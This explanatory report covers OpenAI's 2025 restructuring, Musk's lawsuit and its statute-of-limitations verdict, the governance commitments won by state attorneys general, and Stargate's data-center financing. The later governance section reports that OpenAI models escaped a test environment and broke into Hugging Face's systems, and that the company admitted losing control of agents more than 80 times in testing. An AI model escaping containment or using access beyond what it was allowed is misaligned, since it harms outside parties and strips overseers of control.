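# OpenAI in 2025: Stargate, the Musk lawsuit and the restructuring

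## How was OpenAI set up, and why did Musk sue over it?

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI launched a venture called Stargate to build very large data centers, released an AI model called GPT-5, and converted its business into a more conventional company. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, spent the year in court trying to stop the conversion.

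### The structure from 2015 to 2024

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit, which took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

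As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not sell shares, and donations would not pay for the computers it wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Under an arrangement OpenAI called capped profit, investors in the company could earn only a set multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Microsoft became the largest backer, through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023 worth $13 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

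A charity has no owners to watch over its money, and donors usually lose their say once they have given. In the United States, state attorneys general do that job, and they can go to court if a charity's directors misuse its assets or transfer them for less than they are worth. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so any restructuring had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states.

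OpenAI proposed its first restructuring plan in December 2024. The for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. That duty is fairly loose, because in Delaware only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce it. The PBC would issue ordinary shares without caps on profits. The nonprofit would give up control of the business to the PBC, along with its claim on all profits above the existing caps. In return, it would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and it would spend its wealth on charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring that October, with the nonprofit still in control.

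### What Musk gave, and on what terms

The figure given for Musk's gifts to OpenAI changed during the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated "$44+ million" as undisputed in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), but noted that the record was still cursory. At trial a year later, Musk had to prove the sum. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reported that he offered evidence of $38 million in cash plus other services. $38 million is the better figure for his cash gifts, and the services may account for some of the gap.

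No contract or gift agreement set out terms for Musk's donations, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. By September 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit, and Musk told them to "either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would give nothing more until they committed themselves. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. At a hearing in February 2025 the judge sounded doubtful that anyone would give $45 million on what she called "a handshake", as quoted in Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

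OpenAI replied that the gifts came without conditions, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself, provided he ran it. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk demanded control, stopped paying when his co-founders refused, tried to fold OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, and then left, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He resigned from the board in February 2018. Musk testified that he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity, which is hard to reconcile with a gift made on condition that OpenAI stay a charity. But his lawyers could question Brockman about his journal from those years, in which he had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

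Whether any of this made a binding promise depends on whether Musk gave the money for a specific purpose or for OpenAI's general purposes. Under charity law, a gift for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust, which a court will enforce, while a gift for general purposes leaves the charity free to decide how to use it. The judge told the jury, as an example, that money given to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but money for the hospital in general does not. Musk said his gifts were for the safe development of open-source AI, with the code free for anyone to use, and not for anyone's private enrichment. OpenAI said they were general support. The certificates of incorporation partly support both sides. The founders wrote in them that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", but they promised open-source technology only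 "when applicable".

### The $97.4 billion bid

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped that case and filed in federal court on August 5, 2024. On November 14, he added xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant. The expanded suit contained twenty-six claims. He also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have paused OpenAI's conversion until trial.

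The judge heard that request in early February 2025. On February 10, Musk and a consortium of buyers offered, through his lawyer, $97.375 billion for all the assets of the nonprofit he was suing to protect. The board unanimously refused four days later, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

Musk's offer complicated the December 2024 plan even though it was refused. A charity that gives up its assets must get fair value for them, and until the offer, the only valuation expected was one from OpenAI's own advisers. The offer gave the attorneys general an outside figure to compare with it. The nonprofit eventually received 26 percent of the new company in October 2025. At investors' October 2024 valuation of OpenAI, $157 billion, that stake would have been worth about $41 billion, well under half of Musk's offer. At the March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, it would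 have been worth $78 billion, still less than the offer.

The comparison is rough because Musk was bidding for control as well as a share of future profits, and buyers pay extra for control. But the nonprofit would also have given up control under the December plan, so its regulators had good reason to ask what it would get in return. A better objection is that a rival who expects a refusal can name any price. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board stopped the conversion, which suggests that he wanted leverage at least as much as the assets.

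### Why the judge refused to stop the conversion

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on March 4, 2025. To get one, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that he is likely to win at trial, that he will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair, that fairness between the parties favors him, and that an order would be in the public interest.

Much of the request failed quickly. xAI said that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors, but its evidence was mainly three newspaper articles, with no statement from an investor. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion itself. Musk's side also complained that Microsoft and OpenAI had shared a director and a board observer, but both people had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs raised the point. California law lets only a few kinds of people sue over self-dealing by a charity's directors, chiefly the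 attorney general and the charity's current members, directors and officers, so Musk and Zilis, who were none of these, could not sue OpenAI's directors over it.

The judge took the request to block the conversion much more seriously. She found the emails highly suggestive and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of a promise. But she also saw signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up", which wasn't enough to show that Musk was likely to win. If there was a trust, however, the other tests favored him. She agreed that the public suffers serious and irreparable harm when its money, in the form of tax deductions, pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. She also accepted for the time being that Musk could sue as a donor, and she offered him a fast trial on this claim in the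 fall of 2025. In a footnote, she observed that the $97 billion bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, argued that the question of whether a trust existed kept the case going. Some commentators worried about AI safety went further and saw the order as an opportunity for the state attorneys general and for themselves. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputed that reading. Some caution seems right, because everything the judge wrote in Musk's favor depended on there being a trust, and she had not decided whether there was one.

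### From the injunction to the trial

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear them as outsiders with an interest in the case, in a brief filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly told staff that the nonprofit's control was critical, had used it to recruit them, and would violate the mission by removing it. One of the twelve called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticizing the company. Their account was useful to Musk because they were not his business partners and it did not rely on his emails. However, it was evidence of what OpenAI had told its employees, not of what it had promised a donor. The same month, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit.

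OpenAI countersued in April, accusing Musk of a campaign of bad-faith tactics to slow it down for the benefit of his own AI company. It said these tactics included the February bid, which it called a sham. In August the judge refused Musk's request to dismiss the countersuit. OpenAI's lawyers also used the litigation to subpoena nonprofits that had criticized the restructuring.

On May 1 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty of loyalty that directors owe) but kept those of fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). Four days later OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the suit would continue regardless.

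The fast trial never happened in 2025, and the judge set a jury trial for the spring of 2026. At a hearing in January, she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported. By then the recapitalization of October 2025 had replaced the plan Musk first challenged, and he wanted the court to undo the recapitalization. In a filing on remedies that April, OpenAI (2026) called it substantially different from the earlier plan and noted that Musk had once sought an injunction because the attorneys general might never approve. Neither attorney general had objected. Musk now wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and Altman to leave its board.

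### The trial, and a verdict about dates

Jury selection began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, with three claims left. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit of breaching a charitable trust, accused them and the for-profit company of unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

Musk's lawyers centered their case on the 2023 deal, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and received rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. They pointed to Brockman's equity, worth $30 billion, and to Altman's stakes of more than $1.65 billion in companies that have since signed large contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's best answer was that its nonprofit is now worth about $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that a bank robber gets no credit for the money left in the vault,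 according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether the nonprofit would have had close to $200 billion without outside investors, a question the jury never reached.

The first question was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. The time limit runs from when the plaintiff knows, or should know, that he has a claim. Counting back from the filing date by the length of the limit gives a cut-off date. If Musk knew or should have known of his claim before then, he sued too late, however strong the claim is otherwise.

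| Claim | Date filed | Time limit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

Musk testified that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 deals had not troubled him but the third one did. He said he realized something was wrong in late 2022, when he learned of the $10 billion investment, which by his account removed the profit caps. That date would have put all three claims within the time limits, though unjust enrichment only by a few months. The defendants pointed to earlier events, all before the earliest cut-off. Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017, OpenAI had set up the for-profit in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written on Twitter that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.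 The post was particularly damaging because it was hard to reconcile with his claim that he had not known anything was wrong.

Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to end the case on this ground before trial, because the two sides disagreed about what Musk knew and when, which was a question of fact for the jury. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors decided it unanimously in under two hours. They found that both the charitable trust claim (Question 1 on the verdict form) and the unjust enrichment claim (Question 3) came too late, as Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Following the form's instructions, they skipped the remaining questions, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or what Microsoft had done. The claim against Microsoft still failed, because nobody can be liable for aiding a breach once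 the claim for the breach itself has failed.

The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict. She adopted it at once and said the evidence was strong enough that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* reported that Musk announced in May 2026 that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His prospects look poor because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge noted that what Musk knew, and when, was a factual question. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh said that a losing party can very rarely appeal on such a point. Even a win would only reopen the case,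 since no court has yet decided whether there was a trust.

xAI brought two suits of its own in 2025. One accused OpenAI of poaching engineers to get at xAI's trade secrets; Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without leave to amend, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, and xAI filed its opening brief on appeal in August. The other claimed that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone broke antitrust law, and there xAI settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept up its claims against OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported.

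## Who controls OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring?

The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, but less directly than before. OpenAI Group PBC has run the business since the recapitalization of October 28, 2025, and the nonprofit appoints its directors. At closing, the nonprofit owned 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent, according to Gioino (2026). Mostly the same people sit on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so the directors largely oversee themselves.

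### How the nonprofit kept control

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have given up control. In early 2025 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In April former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter titled *Not For Private Gain*. They asked Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan because it would remove the safeguards that put OpenAI's charitable purpose ahead of profit.

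The petitioners could not block the restructuring themselves, but the attorneys general could go to court. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are all of humanity. She had opened a review in October 2024, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the deal. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also credited its conversations with civic leaders. The attorneys general probably had more influence, because OpenAI needed them not to object and half of a large investment from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank depended on a restructuring.

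After the May decision, OpenAI still intended to remove the profit caps and had not explained how the nonprofit's control would work. The campaigners wrote to the attorneys general again on May 12. On May 15 OpenAI defended the new plan in a letter to Bonta's office, arguing that its unusual structure had put off many potential investors. In June two watchdog groups published The OpenAI Files, which Tech Oversight (2025) described as a compilation from more than 200 sources, with allegations of broken safety commitments and conflicts of interest on the board.

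That August a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that opposed the restructuring. By Calvin's account, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics and said Musk did not fund Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was behind the groups taking his side. The brief explains why OpenAI asked about funding, but its demand for messages with legislators is harder to explain.

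### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for about twenty commitments, nearly all the same in both states. California's attorney general (2025) set out his version in a memorandum with OpenAI dated October 27.

The nonprofit's control comes from its Class N stock. As long as it holds these shares, only its board can appoint directors of OpenAI Group, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or a material part of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or amend its charter in ways that specifically hurt the Class N holder. These rights do not depend on how much of the company the nonprofit owns, so it can keep them even if new investors dilute its stake. But the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N stock.

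The nonprofit has weaker control than it had before. Under the 2019 structure, its board managed the for-profit and could decide any question itself. Now the nonprofit chooses the for-profit's directors and has a direct say only over safety and security and a few other matters that need its approval.

Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed to a charter provision that lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months without the nonprofit's agreement. The campaigners worried that investors could use this power against directors who put the mission first. That would have been difficult at closing. If votes follow ownership, the other shareholders had 74 percent of the votes and would have needed about nine-tenths of those to reach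 two-thirds of the total, which they could not have done without Microsoft. The nonprofit could also have appointed a replacement of its choice. Removal would become easier if the nonprofit's stake were diluted. If it fell to 15 percent, the other shareholders would need less than four-fifths of their votes.

OpenAI Group's charter allows directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, whereas they usually balance it against profit. This is probably the most valuable commitment the attorneys general obtained, because safety decisions are where delay is most likely to cost investors money. But OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. The campaigners regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could also conflict.

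Gioino reported that OpenAI dropped all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured. That change has less legal effect than it suggests, because the memorandum defines the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the recapitalization left in place. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. That promise does not legally bind the company, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

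The nonprofit's most direct power over the company lies with its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left it that September. The SSC can now require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may sit only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

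When the recapitalization closed, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The campaigners argued that if the others put the company first, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would mean very little. It would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders and hostile bidders. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, shortly after Musk's bid, that OpenAI was considering such powers as a takeover defense. The attorneys general required annual training for directors on both boards and at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but that board decides who counts as independent.

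California's attorney general must get at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The notice doesn't let him veto the proposal, but it gives him time to go to court.

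### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

The nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above the caps for ordinary shares. Its 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. In January 2025, the Financial Times had reported that the stake under discussion was worth only about $30 billion.

Whether this was a good trade depends on the size of the old caps, which OpenAI has never disclosed. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps limited investors' total returns to $100 billion and the nonprofit received everything above that.

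| Total to share out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with 26 percent only if the total is below about 1.35 times the cap, or about $135 billion in the example. At the $500 billion valuation, it came out ahead if the real caps added up to more than about $370 billion. The example leaves out the small equity stake that the nonprofit reportedly held before. It also ignores timing, since shares have value now and profits above the caps might never have come. Taylor (2025) said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. But the caps were there for the case in which AGI made OpenAI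 extraordinarily profitable, and in that case the nonprofit has probably given up a great deal.

A warrant partly offsets this loss by entitling the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion before counting any new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss it offsets. The campaigners also saw a conflict of interest in the warrant, because the nonprofit now gains if the company grows quickly, while its own committee is supposed to delay unsafe releases.

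Sales of new shares have since diluted the nonprofit's 26 percent stake, but OpenAI's valuation has risen faster than the stake has shrunk. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake's value at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

At closing, the nonprofit pledged $25 billion for work on health and on making society more resilient to AI, without a timetable. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, including early investments toward the pledge. The campaigners pointed out that $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the nonprofit's wealth, whereas American law would require a private foundation to pay out about 5 percent a year. The comparison is a little harsh, because nearly all of that wealth is in unlisted shares, which are hard to sell in large amounts. But the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only that March,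 and it still had no chief executive in September.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Before the recapitalization, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the nonprofit another source of power. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had built it. The board could therefore have withheld AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, or kept it off the market entirely. The clause also created bad incentives, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing the declaration.

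Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of their partnership on the day the recapitalization closed. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any models built after AGI, would last until 2032. Its rights to the confidential research methods behind them would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

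The panel's role ended in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause. A declaration of AGI would no longer change what either company owes the other. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive license until 2032. The change ended an awkward argument over how to define AGI, but it also completed the nonprofit's loss of a power that OpenAI had once presented as central to its mission. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern."

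### The first year under the new rules

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Musk's trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release. He said its requests for more information had caused delays at other times, and that he had met no pushback. His testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but not whether it acts often enough or whether the delays came before or after the recapitalization. Nobody has said publicly which models were involved or what worried the committee.

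Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." That description leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to halt the company's releases. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that it found no sign of nonprofit staff dedicated to overseeing the company, which leaves that work to part-time directors. The memorandum requires the company to provide the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge, but the contract covering this is not public.

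In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs, or whether it had any part in the decision to continue testing. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule after the breach. The word "potentially" seems right, because a serious security failure does not prove that directors put profit first.

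The same month, OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are significant OpenAI customers. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed its second nonprofit-only director, Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

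Critics called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum in *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the first year, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That overlap supports their criticism, but Christiano was hardly chosen to go easy on the company. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He put that risk at 15 percent over the next three years.

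OpenAI's first annual report on its progress toward its mission was due around the end of October 2026. The company had not published it by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report how the SSC had used its authority and what staff it had. The campaigners also wanted confirmation that the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock market listing.

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and OpenAI Group, without waiting for the nonprofit to deal with the July breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused them of misleading the public about their safeguards and of developing dangerous models without adequate ones. Bonta said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and he accused it of withholding details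 from his investigators. If it did withhold them, the regular meetings that OpenAI promised in the memorandum have not given the state the information it needs. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the breach.

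Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against any company, even without the memorandum. He supported the suit by quoting a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he attributed to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in the statement Christiano published on the day he joined the nonprofit's board.

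## What was Stargate, and how was OpenAI to pay for it?

Stargate began in January 2025 as a joint venture that was to spend $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI in the United States. The venture itself built very little. OpenAI instead signed separate deals with cloud companies and chipmakers, and kept the Stargate name for the resulting data centers. OpenAI rents most of this computing power. It spends far more than it earns and relies on investors to cover the difference.

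### The announcement

President Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside Altman, SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son and Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were to provide the first equity. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Son as chairman.

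Musk wrote on X that the partners didn't have the money, and Altman told him he was wrong. Musk was not a neutral judge, but the promised $100 billion was far behind schedule. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had yet to complete a deal for a single data center.

By then OpenAI was using the name Stargate more loosely, for computing capacity it arranged with Oracle and others. That September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more US sites and said they were on track to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts (GW) by the end of the year. A gigawatt is a billion watts of electric power, the usual measure of a large data center's size. New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW.

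### Who owns the data center in Abilene

Construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in the second quarter of 2024, before Stargate existed. The date comes from *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a count of the US sites by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and public filings.

Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, builds the site and owns it with outside investors. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years, buys Nvidia chips to fill them, and runs the chips as part of its cloud. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. This spares OpenAI the upfront cost of buildings and chips, though its rent has to cover everyone else's costs and profits. It also spreads the risk, because if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and would be left with the chips.

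Most of the other sites work similarly. Epoch AI expected Oracle to own the hardware at five of the seven US sites it counted in April 2026, and SoftBank at the other two, which account for less than a sixth of the planned capacity. SoftBank was supposed to have financial responsibility, so the sites are very different from the venture announced at the White House.

### How the 2025 deals worked

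| Supplier | Size | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Reported $300 billion over about five years, for 4.5 GW | Signed contract |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion, agreed in three steps | Signed contracts |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Signed contract |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW of its systems, with up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
| AMD | 6 GW of its chips, with up to 160 million AMD shares for OpenAI | Signed agreement |
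| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI | Term sheet |

OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, which buy the chips and charge OpenAI for their use over several years. These contracts are its most binding commitments. They and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft total about $610 billion. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. More than half of that lay outside the big rental contracts, and much of this portion was probably still open to change.

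In September 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, proposed to invest in OpenAI, one of its customers. It would buy OpenAI shares in steps, as each gigawatt of its systems came into use. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently told investors that a gigawatt of data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. On those figures, Nvidia would invest about $10 billion in OpenAI for every $35 billion of equipment it sold. The proposal was a letter of intent, which does not oblige either side to complete a deal, and Nvidia warned its shareholders that November that it might never sign a final agreement.

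AMD, Nvidia's main rival, offered its own shares in place of cash. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million of them for one cent each. The first batch becomes available when OpenAI installs its first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the last only if AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price the whole package would be worth $96 billion. In effect, AMD offered OpenAI a discount on its chips at the expense of AMD's shareholders, whose stakes shrink when it issues new shares. The discount grows if the deal pushes up AMD's share price, which rose by more than a fifth on the day the deal was announced.

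OpenAI designs the chips, and Broadcom, which invested nothing, develops and supplies them along with networking equipment. Installation is planned from late 2026 to the end of 2029. OpenAI hoped to get chips that fit its own models better and to depend less on Nvidia.

### The charge that the deals are circular

Critics objected that the same money was going around in a circle. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle buys chips from Nvidia, and all of them report growth that lifts their share prices. Many recalled the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers the money to buy their products and then lost both the loans and the sales when the customers failed.

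The companies replied that the demand was real. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase sales, and that the companies it invested in earned most of their money from customers other than Nvidia. Altman said OpenAI was short of computing power and expected its annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 support the companies' position that OpenAI was not relying on sales to its own investors. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from the audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million that year and Microsoft paid it $303 million. Even if all of that counts as revenue, it is only about 9 percent of OpenAI's total revenue. OpenAI's spending was much more concentrated, with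 about half of it, $17.2 billion, going to Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder.

The Nvidia plan would not have been entirely circular either, because if Nvidia put in $10 billion for every $35 billion of equipment, the other $25 billion had to come from somewhere else. The stronger criticism is about risk. A supplier that owns shares in its customer loses both sales and the value of its shares if the customer fails, and investors who see several companies growing at once may not notice that all of them depend on the same company.

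Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the $100 billion plan. In February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's next funding round, as an ordinary investment that did not depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI installed. Amazon's deal was closer to the plan Nvidia had dropped. Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in the same round, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its contract for Amazon's cloud.

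A 20-year lease that OpenAI signed in August 2026 ties the companies together more tightly than any of the 2025 deals. It covers a campus in Ohio with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, and SoftBank's SB Energy will own and run the site. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares. Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes the site, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell it. Nvidia therefore sells the chips, owns part of the landlord and guarantees part of the lease. It would most likely have to pay after demand for AI computing had collapsed, when its own chip sales would also be falling.

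### Whether OpenAI could afford it

At $500 billion for 10 GW, Stargate works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, the low end of Huang's range. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) puts OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia at 3.2 GW. That comes to only about $9 billion per gigawatt, presumably because the $30 billion leaves out most of the chips.

The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year. That is about five times OpenAI's annualized revenue in July 2025, which was about $12 billion (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve).

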